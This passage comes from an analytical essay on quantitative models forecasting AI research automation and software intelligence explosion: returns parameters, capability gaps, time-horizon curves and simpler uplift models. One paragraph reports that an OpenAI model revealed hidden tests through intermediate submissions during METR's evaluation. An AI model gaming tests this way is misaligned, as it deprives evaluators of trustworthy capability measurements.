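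Other published growth rates lead to quite different values of b for the same effort. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Using nine months, or about 2.5x a year, b is about 0.9. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses a broader measure that includes improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, and gives extra credit for greater capability. By this measure, software doubles every three months, or 16x a year, and b would be about 0.3. Values of 0.3 and 0.9 can therefore describe much the same research record in different units, so a modeller who copies b from one model into another has to convert it first.

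METR uses a range of 0.3 to 1 for b and describes its parameter values as "basically educated guesses", taken from other forecasting models and from asking people. Within this range, b is one of the two parameters that most affect the model's date for 99% automation of AI research. The other is how quickly better AI turns into more automation. But setting b to 0.9 moves the date only from 2032 to 2034, because growing computing power and automation keep adding to effort.

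Work from Forethought, a research organisation, suggests lower values of b. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, drew on evidence of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. Software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which puts b below 1 in the simple equation. The AI Futures Project also expects research to get harder rather slowly, and calls its own estimate fairly aggressive.

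### Davidson and Houlden's corrections

Davidson and Houlden forecast what happens after AI has taken over all AI research. They hold computing power fixed, so further progress comes only from software. Their model has to separate two effects that are both called diminishing returns. One is b, the growing difficulty of research as software improves. The other is crowding, which means that a thousand researchers working at the same time make less than ten times as much progress as a hundred, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same results. Davidson and Houlden allow for crowding, and for the limited supply of computing power, by assuming that doubling AI labour multiplies the pace of software progress by only 2^0.3, or 1.23.

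After full automation, better software supplies more labour, since a company can run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of S then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3 because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^b because further progress is harder. Without any new chips, each doubling therefore comes sooner than the one before if b is below 0.3, and later if b is above 0.3.

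They express this as a ratio, r = 0.3/b, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. They started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they considered the best data available, and then made five corrections.

| Reason for the correction | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | | 1.4 |
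| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve AI after training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy discoveries | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The evidence behind the corrections varies a lot. Davidson and Houlden set the first at 2, between the factor of about 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 or so suggested by studies of human productivity. The 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times for progress in image recognition, nine months from Epoch AI and sixteen months from OpenAI, which had held the level of performance fixed. The 1.45 and the 0.75 are judgements supported by arguments but not by calculation. The last correction assumes that r falls steadily to zero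 as software approaches a limit about ten orders of magnitude away, and that software will advance by three of those orders of magnitude by 2030.

The final model includes diminishing returns explicitly, but its value for r comes from a chain of written corrections, which readers can at least see and change. A reader who rejected the first correction and kept the others in proportion would get an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down after full automation instead of speeding up.

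Forethought checked how much depends on converting capability into efficiency. Counting only improvements in the cost of running AI, Davidson and Houlden put r between 1 and 2 and still thought it fairly likely to be above 1. But this check omits the main estimate's three downward corrections. Applying them in the same proportions would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6, so the check supports acceleration less than it appears to.

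For their simulations, Davidson and Houlden used a median r of 1.2 and set the limits a factor of three either side, at 0.4 and 3.6. The median corresponds to a b of 0.25, and the limits correspond to values from 0.08 to 0.75, or from 0.04 to 1.5 if the crowding effect also takes its most extreme values. They measure software by how many AI researchers it is worth, and on that scale it doubles twice as fast as training efficiency does. Converted to training efficiency, their median b would be about 0.5, well inside METR's range.

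| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter |

These are the initial effects, with crowding at its median. In the simulations, r then falls as software approaches its limits, so even a takeoff that accelerates at first eventually slows down.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. They also saw about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. Erdil and Barnett, whose 2025 work they discuss, doubted that such an explosion would last beyond a single tenfold improvement in algorithms.

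The AI Futures Model has a similar tipping point, but estimates it from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Progress can accelerate through taste alone if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. With Lifland's median values, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. This calculation leaves out growth in computing power and improvements in coding, which the full model includes.

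Before full automation, an error in b moves a forecast date by months or a few years. Afterwards, a change from 0.25 to 0.35 on Davidson and Houlden's scale is enough to turn acceleration into slowdown, and no current estimate is nearly that precise.

### The time it takes to retrain

A better algorithm doesn't improve the AI systems in use until someone trains a new model with it. At the current pace, this delay has little effect. If software efficiency grows 5x a year and training takes three months, the systems in use are behind the best known methods by a factor of about 1.5. If efficiency grew 5x a month during a takeoff, the same three months would leave them behind by a factor of 125. Those systems would be doing the research, so the delay would slow further progress.

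Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left this out, so a gain in software efficiency immediately improved the AI systems producing the next gain. The AI Futures Project now explicitly simulates the leading AI model's training run, so software improvements take effect only through training. The change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameter values and reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff.

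Forethought had tried a simpler treatment a year earlier, in a variant of Davidson and Houlden's model. It reasoned that a company can use some of its software gains to shorten training instead of making the AI more capable. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimated that the pace would otherwise double after about every five doublings of software efficiency, so with retraining it takes about six.

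Including retraining hardly changed their results. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one was 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the chance of fitting in at least ten years was 19% with it and 17% without. One reason is that they had already allowed for training time when they estimated how much full automation would speed up research at the start, so the variant tested only how retraining changes the pace after that. Retraining can also help progress as well as hold it back, because a company whose progress is slowing has time for longer training runs, which make the slowdown gentler.

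The AI Futures Project began simulating training as part of its work on policy. This lets it estimate what would happen if a government limited the computing power available for AI development. With a general allowance for delays added to the final forecast, forecasters would need to make a new judgement for every policy. In August, forecasters who had been lengthening takeoff by hand to allow for training time needed to drop that adjustment to avoid counting the delay twice.

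## The gap between test scores and real work

The equations for research progress forecast how capable AI systems will be. Forecasting when AI can take over a job requires a further step, because most measurements of capability come from tests, and a test is usually easier than the job it represents. The capability gap is the difference between doing well on the test and being able to do the work.

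METR lists several differences between its test tasks and real ones, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes some of them. A computer must be able to score every test task, which limits how much the tasks can involve open-ended work or sensible value judgements, and no task involves other agents. Test tasks also need little background. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that a near-maximal score on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks in their second method, requires changing about 250 lines of code in files that total about 500 lines. They expect a superhuman coder to work in files that total more than 500,000 lines. A forecaster who treats the date of a high test score as the date of automation assumes that these differences take no time to overcome.

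### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic call their second method benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts by estimating when AI will saturate RE-Bench, which they define as an average score of 1.5 on five of the seven tasks. The best human expert would score roughly that with eight hours for each task. The best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but the forecasters used their own, wider ranges. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

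The method then uses a series of milestones, each adding one difficulty to the last. At the first, an AI can complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests. At the next, it can do the same in a very large codebase, then without the tests, and so on up to a superhuman coder. Because the difficulties accumulate, the forecasters can estimate the time between milestones and add up the results. The table gives their medians and 80% intervals, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

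| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| No ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
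| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation adds up random draws from these ranges instead of their medians. It also shortens the total, because AI speeds up research as it approaches the final milestone. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

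Some of the entries are based partly on data. METR's time horizon trend informs the entry for the first gap, and past falls in the price of AI inform the one for cost and speed. The others are mostly guesses. For large codebases, for example, Lifland assumed that the increase in code was equivalent to two doublings in task size, which would take six months at three months each. Lifland halved this to three months because no other difficulty would be increasing at the same time, then divided and multiplied by six to get the interval.

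The forecasters disagreed most about the difficulty of working without feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times, which suggests that the agents relied much more on the scoring. Lifland thought that an AI able to complete very large projects would already have overcome 50–90% of this difficulty. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is enough to choose between estimates of 6 and 18 months.

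That 50–90% is also an attempt to address a weakness of the method. Adding the gaps counts some progress twice unless each estimate leaves out progress the AI has already made on the way to earlier milestones. Nobody has measured this overlap, so the forecasters had to guess it as well.

The model's dates for saturating RE-Bench also did not fit the time horizon trend in its other method, as a critic who writes as titotal pointed out. The conflict is clearest in January 2031, the last date in Lifland's interval for saturation. Lifland thought an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of between half an hour and 15 hours. But the time horizon trend, which starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months, passes 15 hours in mid-2027 and reaches about 12,000 hours, or six working years, by January 2031.

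Lifland agreed that the model should perhaps have left RE-Bench out. It was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time horizon study. Each part had looked plausible by itself, and the conflict became clear only when someone worked out what both implied for the same date.

### A single threshold

A forecaster can also put the whole gap into one number, the test result at which an AI would be good enough for the job. In Lifland and Jurkovic's other method, this is the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. They estimate that it needs six months on real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. On METR's tasks, with METR's way of timing people, they put the requirement at 10 years. The capability gap is therefore a factor of 20, although part of that factor reflects who METR timed rather than the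 tasks.

Lifland's interval for the threshold spans a factor of 14,400. Jurkovic's was narrower, from 16 hours to two working years. This uncertainty affects the date less than these ranges might suggest, because time horizons have grown exponentially. With a doubling every 4.5 months, growth by a factor of 20 takes about 19 months, and growth by a factor of 80, the difference between the two forecasters' medians, takes about 28. Growth across Lifland's whole interval takes a little over five years, or less if the doublings speed up.

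A threshold is simpler than a list of gaps, but harder to adjust when someone disagrees about a single gap. With the list, someone who thinks that large codebases will be a serious obstacle can change one row of the table above. With a threshold, they have to decide how many years to add to the required time horizon to account for large codebases. Lifland gave the benchmarks-and-gaps method considerably more weight for this reason, preferring to model the gaps explicitly instead of raising the required time horizon to allow for them.

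The AI Futures Model nevertheless went back to a threshold for its Automated Coder milestone. A threshold works only while the test can still measure progress towards it. In June 2026, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The AI had sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. If METR counted those attempts as successes, the time horizon was beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. Two months later, the AI Futures Project added coding uplift as an alternative measure, which does not require choosing a time horizon.

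### Distance in effective compute

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, uses a related gap that is defined without test scores. The gap is the extra effective compute needed to go from training AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, to training AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

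Davidson's evidence for the distance between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% pointed to different values. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he guessed that covering the distance might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Data on people suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extended very far beyond the data, this makes a brain ten times as large worth about 120 points, which Davidson thought would be enough. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training, so this comparison suggests a distance of only two orders of magnitude. If the remaining tasks require AI to learn from months of work instead of seconds, the distance would be more than five orders of magnitude.

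The distance in effective compute strongly affects the forecast. Without AI helping with research, Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Two would take only two to three years, because companies could cover the first quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. With AI speeding up research included, his best-guess values gave five years, and the Monte Carlo simulation gave a median of 2.9 years with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5.

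Davidson then adjusted these results by judgement for effects the model leaves out, including delays in training and deploying AI. The median hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 0.3 and 20 years.

The inputs to the argument, such as training computation and brain size, can be measured, but linking them to a share of the economy's work is a guess. Davidson acknowledged that it would be hard to measure what percentage of tasks AI can perform, and that the economy keeps creating new ones. A forecaster could therefore be well past the starting point without knowing it, and would struggle to use the model's record so far to correct the estimate of four. The model also treats effective compute as the only thing AI lacks. It has no separate input for training data, so if a shortage of suitable data keeps AI from doing some kinds of work, the forecaster has to include that in the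 distance too.

### Code that passes its tests

These forecasters had very little direct evidence about the gap. Researchers have since measured parts of it, mostly in software. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran the original developers' tests, which the AI had not seen. The AI's code passed on 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

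METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four attempts had passed the tests, but none was ready for the project to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a human, so the AI's work still had some value. These are rough figures from METR's reviewers, and both projects have stricter standards than much other software.

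In a larger comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 changes by five AI models. The changes were for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR also included human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68. After this correction, approval was still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

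The AIs had only one attempt at each task, whereas human developers normally revise their work after comments. METR thought better instructions could fix many of the problems, so the 24 points partly reflect how people use the AI. Automatic tests written for one particular change may also reject other correct solutions, as OpenAI has noted, though METR found this in only one of the 27 tasks it checked.

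### Faster coding and finished software

Even when AI writes usable code, it may not save developers time. In METR's first productivity trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed their upcoming tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The best AIs of the time could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a forecaster looking only at those scores would probably not have predicted a slowdown.

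METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both intervals included zero. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and between 5% and 25% depending on the context.

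METR considers the second result unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. This problem gets worse as AI improves, so randomised trials of this design become less informative to forecasters.

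Surveys avoid this problem, but they depend on people knowing how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building an elaborate data dashboard. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see the finished work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

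*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub instead of self-reports. It compares developers who started using AI tools with similar ones who had not. The number of saved changes, used as a measure of coding activity, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone. But MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of software releases by 30%.

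The gains shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing it. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in proposed changes and 20% in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The study covers software in general, so the figures may differ at AI companies, where most code is for experiments and never becomes a product.

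### Evidence from inside AI companies

Google DeepMind reported on its own progress in October 2026 in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in AI progress. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

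By late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was instead calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the index might be slow to show a recent change.

METR, an outside group, based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other companies' models reduced the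 estimate to 1.4.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is consistent with the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project took from METR's estimates. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The index also has the same limitation as other tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to more complex work. METR's assessment shows that AI is speeding up the rise in test scores at one company. A model of research progress needs that as an input, but the assessment does not show that the capability gap is closing at the same rate.

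### What a modeller could put in an equation

The difference between test scores and maintainers' approval is the easiest result to use. A modeller could forecast the test score and subtract 24 points. The standard error is only 2.7 points, so the correction easily meets the basic rule that an effect should exceed its standard error. It applies to single attempts at small changes by AIs from 2024 and 2025. For other work, a modeller would have to widen the range by judgement.

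Whether the gap is growing matters more for a date. Suppose test scores rise by 20 points a year. If approval rises equally fast, it reaches any given level 1.2 years after the test score does. METR's best estimate is that approval rises 9.6 points a year more slowly, in which case AI that scores 80% on the tests now would reach 80% approval in 2.3 years. The standard error of the 9.6 is 5.5, so the basic rule narrowly favours including a widening gap. But when METR used only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and the rule would favour leaving it out.

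The results on software releases suggest an equation for bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simple version with two inputs is

releases = (a × coding^(−3) + (1 − a) × other work^(−3))^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, and the −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Setting a to about 0.57 makes releases rise by 30% when AI multiplies coding by 2.8 and people do the same amount of other work. In the equation, even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 33%. This limit depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with a chosen again to match the 30% rise, the limit is 56%.

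An equation like this could keep a model from converting a large increase in code into an equally large increase in research. It would still do little to help predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, because it assumes people will keep doing all the other work. Once AI can also review code and decide what to build, the second input grows too and the limit no longer holds. The modeller still has to estimate when that will happen, which Lifland and Jurkovic tried to do with their list of gaps.

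The list of gaps needs the number of months it takes to cross each one, but most measurements describe a gap's size at one time. Having the same maintainers review the work of new AI models every year would show how quickly the gap measured by those reviews is closing. No comparable test exists yet for choosing research projects or coordinating several of them, so those entries remain guesses.

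## One guessed curve, and models with 33, 8 and 3 parameters

A forecaster who extends the time horizon trend has to guess the shape of a curve instead of filling in a list of gaps. Past results give some idea of how long the next doubling will take, but are much less useful for estimating the fifteenth. The AI Futures Model handles this with a single parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d.

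### How d works

If the first doubling takes t months, the second takes d × t, the third takes d² × t, and so on. With d at 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. With d below 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth. With d above 1, each takes longer. The total time for n doublings is

T = t + dt + d²t + … + d^(n−1)t

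Multiplying both sides by d removes the first term of the series and adds a new one, d^n × t, at the end. Subtracting the result from the original leaves T − dT = t − d^n × t, so

T = t × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, d^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and T never exceeds t/(1 − d). Infinitely many doublings finish by then, so the time horizon becomes infinite.

The table assumes a time horizon that starts at 15 minutes and takes 5 months to double the first time. Lifland estimated in 2025 that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks.

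| d | Months to reach 10 years | Months to reach 1,000 years | Months until the time horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 41 | 46 | 50 |
| 0.92 | 46 | 53 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 57 | 69 | 100 |
| 1 | 81 | 115 | never |
| 1.05 | 121 | 206 | never |

A lower d also makes the required time horizon less important. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,000 adds almost three years to the forecast if d is 1, but less than five months if d is 0.9.

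A year of new results would do little to determine the value of d. Over that year, the time horizon would grow 5.3-fold if d is 1 and 6.1-fold if d is 0.9. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone was far too wide to show such a small difference.

These dates assume that effective compute keeps growing at its present pace. The model measures the difficulty of a doubling by the effective compute it requires, not by the months it takes. Lifland explains this choice in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that companies cannot keep increasing investment and staff as fast as they do now, while automated research could speed up progress.

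### The argument for an infinite time horizon

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* makes two arguments for a d below 1. One relies on the fact that time horizon compares AI with people. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would succeed at least 80% of the time no matter how long the task was, so its time horizon would be infinite. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must get easier at some point. METR's researchers made the same argument when they introduced the measure.

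Today's AIs do worse on longer tasks, so this pattern would have to flatten or reverse. Lifland asks what would happen if human programmers worked 100 times as fast. Suppose a programmer has a 2% chance of completing a task in the usual time. If the programmer has time for 100 independent attempts and can recognise a success, the chance rises to 87%. Lifland still thinks it possible that even a superintelligent AI's success rate would drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, in which case its time horizon would be huge but finite.

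The other argument is that long tasks need a few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, that help with many different projects and at many points within each one. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

The first argument shows only that growth must become superexponential at some point before the time horizon becomes infinite. It is also consistent with decades of steady doublings followed by a sudden switch to superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable but expects a more gradual change.

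Neither argument gives a value for d, so Lifland estimated how hard different increases would be, without knowing which d the answers implied. Comparing an increase from one to four hours with one from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. With a first doubling of 5 months, those values put the limit 71 and 17 months away, respectively. The project tried other functions but found none of similar simplicity that fitted Lifland's intuitions better, so it kept a constant d with a median of 0.92. It rejected 0.7 because that value fitted past results poorly and looked too aggressive compared with other trends.

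### titotal's objections

titotal, a physicist, argued that the record did not justify this curve. There were only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, each with three parameters. One was the superexponential curve, which reached infinity by 2030. The other gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030. The recent speed-up could also be temporary, or a switch to a faster but steady rate of doubling.

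The AI Futures Project agreed that the speed-up was weak evidence and said it relied more on the conceptual arguments. It had given superexponential growth a 45% weight in the AI 2027 model and now thought this was too low. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put the weight at about 90%.

titotal also pointed out that the limit, t/(1 − d), does not contain the starting time horizon. An AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would become infinitely capable on the same date as one that could manage 15 minutes. The project replied that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling. About 36 doublings separate 15 nanoseconds from 15 minutes. If d is 0.9 and a doubling takes 5 months at 15 minutes, it takes 18 years at 15 nanoseconds, and the limit is 181 years away instead of about four. This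 answers the objection, but it also means that a forecaster can't choose t and d separately.

The weak link to past data is harder to defend. Lifland told AXRP that the belief in eventual superexponential growth was not very sensitive to past results, so fitting d to those results felt a bit like cheating. If past results could not have counted against the belief, a good fit to them adds little support. Researchers can test one prediction of Lifland's account sooner, which is that as AIs get better at long tasks, their success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. Lifland thought this was perhaps not happening yet.

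titotal's broader complaint was that the model was too complicated for so little data. The AI Futures Project said that it also preferred simple models, other things being equal. But if it left out dynamics with a large effect, it would want to adjust for many of them by intuition anyway, so it considered it more transparent to put them in the model. For d, this means that readers can see the guess and change it, and many of them found that the forecast changed a great deal.

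### A model with eight parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reported that changing d alone could move the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A visitor to the model's website who set d to 1 got 2042, presumably with other parameters set differently. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine d precisely, and spent about 15 hours building and writing up a model that uses neither time horizon nor d.

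It has two equations. The first is the research-returns equation from earlier, with research effort written out in full:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − b)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much it helps to add labour and computing power. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 99% automation, each gets 100 times as much. The tasks that AI does never delay the rest.

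The second equation gives the automated share:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))

C × S is effective compute, and E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. Automation follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The parameter v sets how steep the curve is. Automation rises from 50% to 73% when effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v).

| What the forecaster sets | Value or range |
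|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further research, b | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined returns to labour and computing power, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of those returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Research staff | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
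| Computing power | 2.6x a year until 2029, then growth slows from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

A rough calculation shows where the forecast comes from. At the middle of the ranges, AI did 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, so reaching 99% requires a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software and computing power together were growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. The simulation's median is later, in 2032, because research gets harder and computing power and staff grow more slowly after 2029, which together outweigh the help from automation. By 2035, research output in most of the simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

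Kwa left out several dynamics that the AI Futures Model includes:

- **Accelerating growth.** Time horizon and d disappear, and software efficiency enters directly.
- **Full automation.** In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105%, so at some point AI can do all of it. Kwa thought 105% looked somewhat arbitrary.
- **Research taste.** Modelling it separately takes about six more parameters. Without them, Kwa's model can't forecast how fast progress would be once AI had replaced all human researchers.
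- **Substitution between tasks.** The AI Futures Model lets extra work on one task make up slightly for a shortage of work on another.

These omissions mostly make the forecast later, and Kwa made several of them deliberately to be conservative. Another simplification makes it earlier. The equation multiplies labour by computing power, so unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even if labour stayed fixed. The AI Futures Model does not allow this.

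In METR's sensitivity analysis, only b and v moved the date much. For slow automation alone to push the median to 2036, raising automation from 50% to 73% would have to take more than 37 times as much effective compute. Labour's share of the returns made little difference, because labour and computing power both grow quickly. The small α also matters, because at the middle of the ranges, 100 times as much labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast.

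### Objections to the simpler model

A member of the AI Futures Project welcomed the model but found it implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that the model's range was narrower than Kwa would give. Another reader added bottlenecks between tasks and found that they delayed the result by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power mattered much more. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. Dropping d had removed one guessed curve, but the forecast now depended on the guessed shape of the automation curve.

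Kwa mainly argued that researchers could estimate uplift more tightly than d. The AI Futures Project member doubted this, and Kwa's example shows why. Kwa used the AI Futures Project's published figure of 1.6 for uplift at the start of 2026, which in Kwa's model means AI was doing 37.5% of the work. If the share was 20% a year earlier, and effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, the S-shaped curve reaches 95% in about 3.9 years.

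But 1.6 was an outdated number that the project had forgotten to correct. Its actual estimate was 1.8, which shortens the wait to 2.7 years. Kwa's own estimate of uplift was between 1.4 and 2.5, which in the same calculation gives a wait of from about 8 years down to 1.4 years. The two of them agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

Another reader objected to treating the jump from 2028 to 2049 as a fault. The reader argued that if nobody knows whether growth will accelerate, a good model should give a wide range, and a narrow one will make people overconfident. Kwa replied that measuring uplift directly would avoid the poorly understood link between time horizon and automation, and that forecasters should not artificially widen a model's range to match their overall view. The reader answered that the uncertain estimate should stay in until someone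 makes those measurements.

Kwa is right that a better measurement could make d unnecessary, but no such measurement existed in February 2026. The model's narrow range came partly from ruling out accelerating growth. Kwa had labelled this a conservative assumption, so careful readers could allow for it unless they saw only "2032".

### A model with three parameters

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had also come to prefer uplift. Its update describes a model simple enough to run on a calculator. The model assumes that the gain from AI, meaning coding uplift minus 1, grows exponentially until it is large enough for an Automated Coder. The 1 is subtracted because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help.

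Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and a required uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

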